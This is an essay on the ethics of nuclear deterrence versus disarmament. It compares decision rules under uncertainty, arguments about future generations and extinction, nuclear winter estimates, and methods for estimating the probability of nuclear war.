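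Defenders of deterrence estimated that the risk of war was small with the deterrent and that an attack was nearly certain without it. Lackey preferred to argue at length that these estimates were false. If Kenny answers only that nobody knows the probabilities, a defender can ask why anyone should then give up a policy that has not yet failed, whereas Lackey's approach at least gives the defender an argument to answer.

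It also takes less knowledge to refute an estimate than to replace it. Lackey could argue that a Soviet attack on a disarmed America was much less than 95 per cent likely without knowing whether it was 5 or 25 per cent likely. With his factor of fifteen and a 2 per cent chance of war under deterrence, disarmament has fewer expected deaths as long as the chance of attack is below 30 per cent, which both figures are. But if the true chance might be 40 per cent, Lackey has to do more than refute the 95 per cent figure, because he needs to show that no believable figure reaches 30 per cent.

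### Probabilities implicit in a choice

Defenders of calculation reply that a government has to choose a policy even if it refuses to state its probabilities, since keeping the present arsenal is also a choice. If it accepts Lackey's arithmetic and still keeps the deterrent, it is treating the chance of attack after disarmament as above the break-even point. The decision still depends on this judgement when the government leaves it unstated, but nobody can then challenge the judgement.

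An example in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek 2024) shows why a consequentialist can't simply ignore chances. A psychopath is thinking of connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he connected it, since the coin might land tails. Hájek argues that a theory concerned only with what *would* happen therefore can't explain why the act is so wrong. Goodin can explain it, because he asks what *might* happen. But suppose the psychopath must connect either this device or a second one, which goes off only if a particular ticket wins a billion-ticket lottery. Both make catastrophe possible, so Goodin's categories don't favour the second device, though it is obviously the better choice. Goodin could answer that the odds of coins and lotteries are known, while he thinks those of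 nuclear war are not.

The claim that every choice contains a probability also has limits. A choice reveals what a government believes only if one knows what rule the government follows. A government that disarms because of maximin might think war under deterrence quite unlikely. Even if a government minimises expected deaths, its choice reveals only which side of the break-even point its estimate lies on, and that estimate could be 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. Goodin quotes Daniel Ellsberg's complaint that flattering his "best judgment" will not push him into action, because he knows how little it is based on. Writing a number down exposes it to criticism, but readers may also mistake a guess for a finding.

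#### Why not fifty-fifty

In *Wiblin, Probability, and Nuclear War*, a guest post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, Rob Wiblin argues against the view that an event must have a probability of 50 per cent if nothing is known about how likely it is. He asks for the probability of total nuclear war in the next hundred years, in the hundred years after that, and at some point in the two hundred years combined. On this view, someone who knows nothing about any of these would have to say 50 per cent each time.

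Those answers are consistent only if war in one century always means war in the other. If war could happen in just one of them, the probability for the two centuries together must be higher than 50 per cent. If the centuries were independent, like two tosses of a coin, it would be 75 per cent. They may not be, since, as The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* points out, what happens on one occasion can change the odds on the next, but nobody has reason to think that war in one century guarantees war in the other.

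Scholars have made more sophisticated assumptions of the same kind. In *Uncertainty and Deterrence* (2016), Ben-Haim criticises a model of deterrence by Barry Nalebuff in which each side starts by assuming that an unknown feature of its opponent is equally likely to take any value from zero to one. Nalebuff chose this assumption to make the analysis easier. Ben-Haim wonders how such a model could capture President Nasser's uncertainty in the mid-1960s about how Israel would react if Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran.

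### Using a set of probabilities

The remaining problem, according to *The Ethics of the Bomb* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1990), is that nobody knows the size or probability of the harms, so people need some way to decide under uncertainty. One four-step method keeps probabilities but doesn't require a single figure for each event.

A government lists every combination of probabilities that its evidence allows and calculates each policy's expected value under each combination. It then compares the policies two at a time and rejects any policy that is worse than the other under every combination. All remaining policies are permissible.

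Suppose the chance of two-sided war under deterrence is between 1 and 5 per cent, and the chance of a one-sided attack after disarmament is between 10 and 40 per cent. These ranges are invented. If it is sure to happen, a one-sided attack scores 100 for expected harm and a two-sided war scores 1,500. The table also includes a third policy, deterrence with the missiles on higher alert, which raises the chance of war by one percentage point and has no other effect.

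| Chance of war under deterrence | Chance of attack after disarmament | Deterrence | Deterrence on higher alert | Disarmament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| 1% | 40% | 15 | 30 | 40 |
| 5% | 10% | 75 | 90 | 10 |
| 5% | 40% | 75 | 90 | 40 |

The government can reject higher alert, because it scores 15 points worse than ordinary deterrence in every row. The ranges alone don't show this, since 15 to 75 overlaps with 30 to 90, but the rule compares the policies under the same probabilities.

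Neither deterrence nor disarmament can be ruled out, because deterrence is better in the second row and disarmament is better in the other three. Choosing disarmament because it is better in more rows would treat the four rows as equally likely, which repeats the mistake of assuming fifty-fifty odds.

Better evidence could still settle the matter without giving an exact probability. The government could reject deterrence if the evidence showed that the chance of war under deterrence was at least 3 per cent, because deterrence would then score at least 45 and disarmament at most 40. It could reject disarmament if the evidence showed that the chance was at most 0.6 per cent, because deterrence would then score at most 9 and disarmament at least 10.

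This method answers much of Goodin's complaint. If theorists disagree about whether a new missile makes war more likely, the set can include probabilities on which it does and others on which it doesn't. But the wider the ranges, the fewer policies the rule excludes, and a government that took Goodin's scepticism literally might exclude hardly any. A government would also have to defend the limits of its ranges, and one that can't justify a figure of 3 per cent may find it just as hard to justify an upper limit of 5 per cent.

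The rule would also permit one administration to dismantle the arsenal and the next to rebuild it. If the reversal came quickly, the country would have paid for both and gained nothing.

### Asking how wrong the estimates can be

Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed a method called robust satisficing that requires no probabilities. To "satisfice" is to meet a requirement, even if the result falls well short of the best possible. The planner starts with a best estimate of how each policy will turn out and sets the worst outcome he could tolerate as the requirement. He then works out how wrong each estimate could be before the policy failed to meet it. This margin of error is the policy's robustness, and he chooses the more robust policy.

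Ben-Haim's main example is a state deciding whether to start a war. Its best estimate is that holding back will lead to less destruction, because the other side doesn't seem to want war either. But this estimate is less reliable than its estimate of the destruction if it starts the war, since the enemy might think differently and strike first. Holding back is more robust if the state can accept only a little damage, but starting the war is more robust if it can accept a great deal, because the outcome is bad but easier to predict. Deterrence can therefore fail even though both sides' best estimates favour peace. Ben-Haim applies this reasoning to Israel's decision to attack in June 1967, but doesn't claim that Israeli leaders reasoned this way.

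To apply the method to deterrence and disarmament with invented figures, suppose a government's best estimate is a 10 per cent chance that deterrence ends in nuclear attack or domination and a 6 per cent chance that disarmament does. No superpower has ever disarmed, so the government trusts the second estimate less. For each step of error it allows for, it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster under deterrence and 4 under disarmament. The next table shows how many steps of error each policy can withstand.

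| Highest chance of disaster the government will tolerate | Deterrence | Disarmament | More robust policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | Disarmament |
| 12% | 1 | 1.5 | Disarmament |
| 14% | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 20% | 5 | 3.5 | Deterrence |

Under Ben-Haim's method, a government that insists on a chance of disaster no higher than 12 per cent should disarm, because disarmament meets that requirement over a wider range of errors. If it can tolerate 20 per cent, it should keep the deterrent, even though disarmament is still safer on its best estimate. Under a worst-case rule, a government that assumed its understanding was wrong by four steps would choose deterrence whatever its requirement, because the worst figures would be 18 per cent for deterrence and 22 per cent for disarmament.

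The method needs a starting estimate, which Goodin thought nobody could supply, and a judgement about how much faster the error grows in one estimate than in the other. If each step added 2 points to the estimates for both policies, disarmament would be more robust at every level in the table. Robustness also doesn't show how likely the errors are. In the last row, deterrence can tolerate five steps of error and disarmament only three and a half, but the difference matters only if an error of more than three and a half steps is a serious possibility. Ben-Haim offers the method as an aid to judgement rather than a precise calculation, and he draws his own curves without numbers.

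## How the loss of future generations changes the ranking

Goodin and Kenny both treated all-out nuclear war as being on a different scale from other disasters, so its exact probability hardly mattered to them. McMahan also thought war far worse than domination, mainly because it could prevent later generations from existing. The worse war is, the less a government has to know about its probability to justify disarming. If war is bad enough, the government only needs to know that disarming would make war slightly less likely.

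### McMahan's argument

McMahan numbers the steps of his case for disarmament, and the seventh is his conclusion.

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for people in the United States and its allies, and for everyone else, including the Soviets.
2. Preventing nuclear war is therefore considerably more important than preventing Soviet domination.
3. Deterrence will probably prevent domination, but it has a significant chance of leading to nuclear war within about 30 years.
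4. Replacing deterrence with a non-nuclear defence would lower the chance of war and raise the chance of domination, but the rise would not be significantly larger than the fall.
5. The other bad effects of the change, even added to the higher chance of domination, would not outweigh the lower chance of war.
6. A policy is better than another if it lowers the chance of a very bad outcome without raising the chance of a much less bad one by significantly more, and has no other bad effects that cancel the gain.
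7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament with a non-nuclear defence would therefore be better than the existing policy of deterrence.

Steps 4 and 6 compare changes in probability, so the argument doesn't strictly depend on step 3's claim about the level of risk. A fall in the chance of war from 30 to 28 per cent matters as much as a fall from 3 to 1 per cent.

For people already alive, he supports step 1 partly by appealing to liberty. Someone who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death after a Soviet takeover, but people who would rather live would have no such choice in a war.

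McMahan thinks the strongest challenge to step 5 is that American disarmament might make a conventional war in Europe more likely. He replies that an army able to defeat an invasion deters one without threatening punishment, and that NATO's European members alone had a substantially larger combined economy than the Warsaw Pact. He adds that supporters of nuclear weapons often described modern conventional war as almost as terrible as nuclear war. If they were right, the prospect of conventional war should deter almost as well.

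### Why it matters that future people exist

A war cannot harm people who never exist, so some philosophers concluded that the only reasons for wanting future generations come from the interests of the living, such as the wish to have children. On this view, concern for future people counts against disarmament, which might leave them living under Soviet rule, but gives no reason to prevent human extinction.

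McMahan answers with a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviets came to dominate the world, people would meet and marry different partners and conceive children at different times, so different children would be born. Eventually nobody alive would have existed without the takeover. As long as their lives were worth living, the takeover would not have made them worse off. So the reason to prevent Soviet rule over future people must be that the world would be better without it, rather than that particular people would be better off. By that standard, McMahan thinks, it matters more that future people exist and have lives worth living than that they are free of Soviet rule.

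McMahan also argues that creating a person can benefit that person. It would be wrong to create someone whose life would be worse than no life at all, and he thinks this is because doing so would harm that person. If so, creating someone with a good life should benefit them. Anyone who accepts a moral reason to benefit people then has some reason to create people with good lives.

A critic can reply that an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody, and that failing to create a happy person is bad for nobody. McMahan calls this the Complainant Requirement and rejects it with another of Parfit's examples. A society could adopt a policy that slightly benefits people now but greatly lowers the quality of life in the distant future. The policy would change who was born, so the people living in that worse future would owe their existence to it and could not complain. The requirement therefore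 permits the policy, even though adopting it seems clearly wrong. However, both futures in this example contain people, so someone could agree that future people should live well and still see no duty to ensure that future people exist.

McMahan admits that benefits to future people don't fully explain why extinction would be so bad. Failing to settle a second planet might deny life to as many people as extinction would, yet extinction seems far worse. He explains the difference partly by the loss to the living, who depend on later generations to continue their projects and preserve their culture, and partly by the value that the continued development of human culture has in itself. He thinks Schell made the first point eloquently in *The Fate of the Earth*, but says Schell's account of why future generations matter relied on controversial assumptions without defending them.

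#### Ninety-nine per cent and everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. *Nuclear Disarmament* (Nelson, 2009), a preprint on risk analysis, reports this comparison at second hand.

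This could be true because so many people might live later. *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (Rendall 2007) quotes an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan and Richard Turco that about a quadrillion people will have lived if humanity lasts another 10 million years or so, like a typical successful species. The world had roughly 5 billion people in the mid-1980s, so extinction then would have prevented about 200,000 times as many lives as it ended.

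McMahan would not just multiply by that number. If every extra life worth living made the world better by a fixed amount, a vast population with barely tolerable lives would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid it, McMahan treats the quality of life and the number of lives as separate values, and thinks that below a certain quality, no number of extra lives can make up for a further decline in quality. His argument can therefore support the claim that preventing extinction is "of the utmost moral importance" without showing that extinction is 1,000 or 200,000 times as bad as anything else.

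### What a very large ratio does to the arithmetic

Suppose a government nevertheless decides that war is 1,000 times as bad as domination. By the break-even formula already applied to Kavka's test, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of war then outweighs any rise of less than 100 points in the chance of domination. A 100-point rise would take domination from impossible to certain, so almost no increase in the chance of domination from disarming could change the result.

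The next table assumes that disarming raises the chance of domination by 40 points.

| How many times as bad as domination war is | Disarmament is better if the chance of war falls by more than |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 points |
| 50 | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.04 points (1 in 2,500) |
| 100,000 | 0.0004 points (1 in 250,000) |

But a large ratio magnifies a rise in the chance of war just as much as a fall. If war is 1,000 times as bad as domination and disarming raises the chance of war by 0.1 percentage points, deterrence is better even if a disarmed country runs no risk of domination. The ranking then depends almost entirely on whether disarming makes war more or less likely. If a government's evidence is consistent with either a small rise or a small fall, it can't rank the policies, however bad it thinks war would be.

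Remote possibilities can therefore determine the ranking. McMahan considers the objection that American disarmament might free the Soviet Union to attack China's nuclear forces. He thinks that damage to their reputation would restrain the Soviets more than fear of American retaliation, which would be very unlikely anyway. An error of 0.1 points in estimating this risk would hardly matter with a ratio of 5, but could reverse the ranking with a ratio of 1,000.

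#### How likely a war is to cause extinction

The ratio of the badness of war to that of domination depends partly on the chance that a war would cause extinction, which nobody has measured. Suppose that a war humanity survives would be 10 times as bad as domination, and that extinction would be a million times as bad. A war with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction would then be, on average, about 1,010 times as bad as domination, while a war with a 0.001 per cent chance would be only about 20 times as bad.

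McMahan wrote his essay in the spring of 1983, when most scientists seemed to think extinction unlikely. He later added a note saying that research on nuclear winter had led scientists to think extinction much more probable. But Lackey wrote in 1987 that if the nuclear winter hypothesis was correct, a large war might kill two billion people, "but this is still not omnicide". *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review, also concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

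McMahan replies that his argument doesn't depend on extinction, because a large war would greatly reduce the number of future people and the quality of their lives. This is true, but the loss would be much smaller than from extinction. Carl Sagan and Turco's estimate works out at about 100 million births a year. A war that halved births for 500 years would prevent 25 billion lives, which is about five times the population of the mid-1980s but only 1/40,000 of a quadrillion. A war that humanity survives can still be much worse than domination, but the enormous ratios come almost entirely from the chance of extinction.

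#### If domination never ended

McMahan assumes that Soviet domination could not be expected to last forever. Permanent domination would also affect every later generation. If life under domination is a tenth less valuable than life in freedom, permanent domination would be a tenth as bad for future people as extinction. If a war has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and domination has a 50 per cent chance of being permanent, domination is five times as bad for the future as war. If the chance of permanence is 1 per cent, war is ten times as bad as domination.

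The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 supports McMahan's assumption, though the Soviet Union was never the only nuclear superpower. But a defender of deterrence doesn't have to think that permanent domination is likely. If extinction would be a million times as bad as temporary domination, permanent domination would be 100,000 times as bad. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that domination would be permanent would then make its expected harm about 100 times that of temporary domination. Anyone who lets a small chance of extinction decide the question has to treat a small chance of permanent domination the same way.

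### Passing the risk to later generations

Rendall raises a different objection, that deterrence protects people alive now while putting people born later at risk. He assumes, as its defenders claim, that nuclear weapons make war very unlikely. At 1 per cent a year, however, the cumulative chance of nuclear war exceeds 50 per cent after 69 years. Generations that live before the war benefit from a lower risk of conventional war, while those born afterwards live with the damage.

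Rendall borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which institutions people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would have. Rendall asks what they would choose if they didn't know when they would be born. He thinks people who might be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700 would not agree to rely on thousands of nuclear weapons. He gives a similar answer to those who want to preserve free institutions for posterity. We would not want the Crusaders to have risked a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian, and people thousands of years from now may care as little about the Cold War.

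How far ahead a government looks can change which policy is safer. Suppose that keeping nuclear weapons carries a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, while disarming carries a one-time 10 per cent chance during the change and 0.1 per cent a year afterwards. Over ten years, the chance of war is about 5 per cent if the government keeps its weapons and 11 per cent if it disarms. Over a hundred years, the chances are about 39 per cent and 19 per cent. Nelson reaches the same conclusion with a more general model. The case for disarming is strongest when a government gives every generation equal weight and weakest when it gives most weight to the present one.

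#### Nye's answer

Rendall was partly answering Joseph Nye's book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). Nye restated his position in The Strategist in 2022. He thinks we owe future generations "roughly equal access to important values", including equal chances of survival, but not a world without risk. He also objects to adding up the interests of centuries of unknown people, since nobody knows what they will value in 8,000 years. The physicist Richard Garwin calculated that if the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth every year, the chance that war ever happens is about 5 per cent. Nye thinks we can live moral lives with a risk of that size.

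Deterrence can give later generations an equal chance only if the risk of war declines. If it stays at 1 per cent a year, people born in a hundred years have only a 37 per cent chance of inheriting a world that has avoided nuclear war. On Garwin's figures, their chance is about 95 per cent, and nearly all the risk comes in the first 25 years, when many of the people who accepted it are still alive. Nye's principle can therefore justify deterrence only as long as governments keep making it safer.

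Rendall thought that cutting the risk by a fifth every year was too much to hope for. If the cuts stopped after ten years, the annual chance of war would stay at about 0.11 per cent, and the cumulative chance would pass 50 per cent about 600 years later. That is much longer than 69 years, but short compared with the 10 million years in Carl Sagan and Turco's estimate.

Rendall still doesn't recommend that Russia and the United States disarm completely. He fears that in a crisis they would race to rearm with poorly controlled weapons, and that whichever side thought it was ahead might attack. He recommends about 200 warheads each, even if this made war more likely, because a smaller war soon would be better than a larger one later. McMahan also says that moving to minimal deterrence would certainly reduce the chance that a war led to extinction. It would let the United States test the Soviet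 response before giving up its last weapons.

If avoiding extinction matters more than anything else, the size of the arsenals can matter more than the chance of war. Suppose a war with large arsenals has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and a war with small ones has a 0.01 per cent chance. Small arsenals would then carry a lower risk of extinction unless they made war at least 100 times as likely.

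### Nuclear winter and Lackey's factor of fifteen

Smoke causes a nuclear winter only if it rises above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. It can then block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail even in countries that took no part in the war. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion. Reisner and colleagues predict that less soot would form and spread, so the consequences would be less severe.

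The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, doesn't choose between these estimates. Its committee did no modelling and left out radioactive fallout. It found that every step adds uncertainty, from how the weapons are used and how cities burn to how societies respond to food shortages. Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. Some also assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, but the committee thought about half was more likely.

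Scientists agree more about what soot would do in the upper atmosphere than about how much would get there. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgement. Such bias would be a reason to check their work carefully, but it wouldn't show how much soot would rise. A United Nations panel expects to report in 2027.

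In the abstract for CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026) at Stanford University, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon says that explosions could kill hundreds of millions of people, and that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many. Other effects are much smaller. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that an India–Pakistan war producing 5 million tonnes of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century. A war between the United States and Russia producing 150 million tonnes would slightly reduce skin cancer deaths, because the soot would block so much ultraviolet light.

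These estimates could raise or lower Lackey's factor, the ratio of deaths in a two-sided war to deaths in a one-sided attack. The table below starts from invented figures of 150 million direct deaths in a two-sided war and 10 million in a one-sided attack, then adds deaths from famine. The famine figures come from Xia and colleagues, whose estimate for a war between India and Pakistan stands in for a one-sided attack that burned many cities. The table applies Lackey's method to a war today, because 5 billion deaths would have been about the whole population of the world in 1985.

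| Famine deaths | Factor | Disarmament always has fewer expected deaths if the chance of war under deterrence is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 6.7% |
| 5 billion after a two-sided war, none after a one-sided attack | 515 | 0.2% |
| 5 billion after a two-sided war, 2 billion after a one-sided attack | 2.6 | 39% |
| 5 billion after either | 1.03 | 97% |

The possibility of nuclear winter therefore greatly strengthens Lackey's argument if a one-sided attack would be too small to cause one, and badly weakens it if the attack would be large enough. Even a small attack might kill many people indirectly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that a "limited" exchange could raise food prices sharply and disable water and power systems far from the explosions.

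The estimate for India and Pakistan also casts doubt on one of Rendall's reasons for choosing 200 warheads each, which was that Carl Sagan and Turco thought a war at that level would risk far less serious climatic effects. The National Academies' scenario for a war between regional powers involves only 150 warheads in total. If a war of roughly that size could starve 2 billion people, Rendall's arsenals would still be large enough to cause a global famine.

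A severe nuclear winter would also make a large attack on a disarmed country less attractive, because the attacker's own harvests would fail even if nobody fired back. Ross says some scientists call this "self-assured destruction". A Soviet government that expected this would have had a strong reason to use few weapons against a disarmed America, or none. One-sided attacks would then be less likely and less deadly, which strengthens Lackey's case for disarmament. A government that trusted the weapons laboratories' milder results would have had less reason to hold back.

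## What evidence can say about the probability of nuclear war

If war is far worse than domination, a small error in the estimated probability of war can reverse the ranking of the policies. Since the 1980s, engineers and forecasters have tried to estimate that probability by counting the years without a war, modelling false alarms and asking experts. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a book from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Scouras (2021) collected individual estimates and found that they differed widely and came from intuition or very simple analysis.

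### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so by 2026 rival powers had held nuclear weapons for 77 years without fighting a nuclear war. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from such a record (it is different from the Laplace criterion for choosing between policies). If an event has happened k times in n trials, its estimated chance on the next trial is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Counting each year as a trial, no wars in 77 years gives 1/79, or about 1.3 per cent a year.

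The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every annual chance of war from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. It therefore gives a chance of one half for the first year, which is the fifty-fifty guess that Wiblin criticised. The Jeffreys prior, an alternative starting assumption, gives more weight to chances near 0 and 100 per cent. With this prior, the formula becomes (k + ½)/(n + 1), and the estimate from the same record falls by about half, to 0.5/78, or 0.6 per cent.

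If the risk of nuclear war had been 3.9 per cent a year, the chance of going 77 years without one would have been just under 5 per cent. That makes 3.9 per cent a rough 95 per cent upper bound on the annual risk. The record gives no lower bound, because it is also consistent with a risk of zero.

Differences in annual risk matter more over long periods. A risk of 1 per cent a year compounds to 39 per cent over 50 years, while 0.1 per cent a year compounds to 5 per cent. In *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, a research report for the US Air War College, Steward (2017) concludes that the available data and arguments can't distinguish an expected rate of one war in 100 years from one in 10,000 years. The arithmetic supports his conclusion. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war had a 46 per cent chance of occurring if the annual risk was 1 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance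 if it was 0.01 per cent. Someone who first thought these two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

Lackey tried to set a lower bound on the risk through his comparison with road deaths. If deterrence has at most a 5 per cent chance of lasting his 10,000 years without a catastrophe, the annual risk must average at least 0.03 per cent. The risk could still be anywhere between 0.03 and 3.9 per cent, and the lower figure comes from Lackey's view of how nations behave rather than from data.

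Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer who wrote a chapter of Scouras's book, argues in a similar way for a higher minimum. At 0.1 per cent a year, present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. The Cuban missile crisis was the only crisis of its severity in the 66 years after 1955, so Hellman would expect about 15 such crises in 1,000 years, and he thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. He therefore rejects 0.1 per cent as too low, and he rejects 10 per cent as too high because the world survived those 66 years. He settles on roughly 1 per cent, with a range from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent.

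Hellman's minimum depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, which the people who managed it disagreed about. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, Kennedy's range implies an annual risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent from these crises alone. Bundy's figure implies at most 0.015 per cent, which is far below Hellman's minimum and half the one Lackey's comparison suggests.

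Steward counts three crises in which nuclear war was a real possibility: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War in 1973 and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan in 1999. If each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, there was about a 70 per cent chance that all three would end without one. If each had a 50 per cent chance, there was still a one in eight chance of that outcome.

A constant annual rate also leaves out how much the risk rises during crises like these. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. A quiet year may therefore be much safer than average, and a forecast for the next 50 years depends heavily on how many crises occur.

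### Near misses as evidence of safety or of luck

When Kennedy and Bundy made their estimates, neither knew about one of the most dangerous incidents of the crisis. American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface, without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. According to an account published in 2002, one submarine captain ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to surface instead.

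Hellman thinks 25 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the crew would have used it, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. This is a very rough way to estimate a probability. Soviet procedures required three officers to agree before firing, so a defender of deterrence could argue that the safeguard worked as planned.

Weiner's *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* contrasts two ways of reading near misses. The usual account is that deterrence fails "safe", because people stay calm and technical safeguards work. Weiner finds it more convincing that the world was lucky. She mentions the hydrogen bombs that fell over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and probably should have exploded. She also mentions Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system falsely reported five American missiles. Petrov said his colleagues were lucky that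 he was on shift that night.

Counting near misses doesn't show which reading is right. Suppose historians know of five incidents in 77 years that could have led to war. Applying Laplace's rule to incidents instead of years gives the next one a 1 in 7 chance of leading to war, which makes the annual risk 0.9 per cent. Suppose the archives then reveal 15 more. Incidents are now four times as common, but 20 have ended peacefully instead of five, so the chance that the next one leads to war falls to 1 in 22. The annual risk rises only slightly, to 1.2 per cent.

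Evidence about what stopped each incident from leading to war is more useful. An incident is some evidence of safety if several independent safeguards were still in place when the alarm ended. It suggests luck if the outcome depended only on one officer's judgement and others in his position would have judged differently.

Hellman illustrates the value of such evidence with the supersonic airliner Concorde. It had no fatal accidents until a crash in July 2000, but its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. An investigator could have seen the danger before anyone died, and could have used data from other aircraft to estimate how often a fuel leak leads to a fire and a fire to a crash. No comparable data exist on what leaders do once they believe a nuclear attack is under way. Hellman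 suggests using war games and past failures of non-nuclear deterrence, but people in a war game may act differently from real leaders because they know nobody will die.

### What survivors can't observe

Nobody could look back on a war that killed everyone, so people might see a peaceful record even if the risk had been high. If 1,000 planets each had a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war every year, about 461 would have had no war after 77 years. If every war caused extinction, all the remaining observers would live on those 461 planets and see an unbroken peace. Any remaining observers would see the same thing if the annual risk were 10 per cent, although on average fewer than one of the 1,000 planets would then still have observers.

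Philosophers can disagree about what these observers should conclude. If the observers take their own existence as given, they can learn nothing about the risk from an unbroken peace, because they could not have seen anything else. But if they reason that a high risk would have made their existence unlikely, then the fact that they exist is evidence that the risk was low.

The dispute matters much less if most nuclear wars leave survivors, as most of the research on extinction suggests. Suppose only one war in ten causes extinction and no planet has more than one war. About 946 planets still have observers, and 49 per cent of those have had no war, compared with 46 per cent if no war caused extinction. Survivorship therefore hardly affects estimates of the chance of a war that people would live to record, though it could seriously distort estimates of the chance of extinction.

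### Models of war by mistake

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models one route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events and conditions that could produce a disaster. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold at once and adds the rates of events that would each be enough on their own.

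For example, suppose each of two countries has one serious false alarm a year, 5 per cent of these alarms reach the national leader as apparent attacks, and leaders respond to 10 per cent of those by launching. Each country then launches by mistake at a rate of 0.5 per cent a year (1 × 0.05 × 0.10), and the combined rate is 1 per cent a year.

The actual model has more steps. In the American system, staff hold a first-stage conference when a single sensor reports a possible missile, a more serious second-stage conference if another kind of sensor confirms the report, and a third, which includes the president, if they are highly confident of an attack. Barrett and colleagues used American records from 1977 to 1983, when there were between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year and either none or two at the second stage. They put the annual chance of a crisis between the two countries at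 0 to 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent. They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from the range they had set for it.

The average result was a 2 per cent annual chance of war by mistake. The median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis lowered the average to 1 per cent, the median to 0.3 per cent and the lower end of the range to 0.001 per cent.

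The top of the main range, 7 per cent a year, is hard to reconcile with history, because at that rate the chance of 77 years without a war would be less than half a per cent. But the model leaves out deliberate attacks, unauthorised launches and every other pair of countries, so the total risk of nuclear war must be higher than the true risk of the one kind it covers.

The fault tree also depends on the assumption behind Laplace's rule. Barrett and colleagues had no cases in which an alarm reached the final stage or a leader launched by mistake. For both steps, they started by treating every probability as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of times nothing had happened. If there had been fewer false alarms, there would have been fewer occasions on which nothing happened, so the model would give each alarm a higher chance of reaching the final stage. Halving the number of false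 alarms therefore cuts the estimated risk of war by less than half.

### Asking experts

Forecasters can draw on all of this evidence at once, but they give very different answers. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent, with a median of 20 per cent. No attack occurred, which rules out the answer of 100 per cent but is consistent with the median, since an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times out of five. Most of the respondents who expected an attack had terrorists in mind, so their answers are poor estimates of the risk of war between states.

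Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*, ran what they describe as the largest survey of this kind. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, while a sample of the American public gave 10 per cent. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the study's two surveys.

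Superforecasters have a better record than most, but mainly on questions that could be checked within six months. Most of these forecasts about nuclear war can't be scored for years, so Williams and colleagues also asked participants to predict the median expert's answer. That tests how well participants know expert opinion, which may or may not be right about war.

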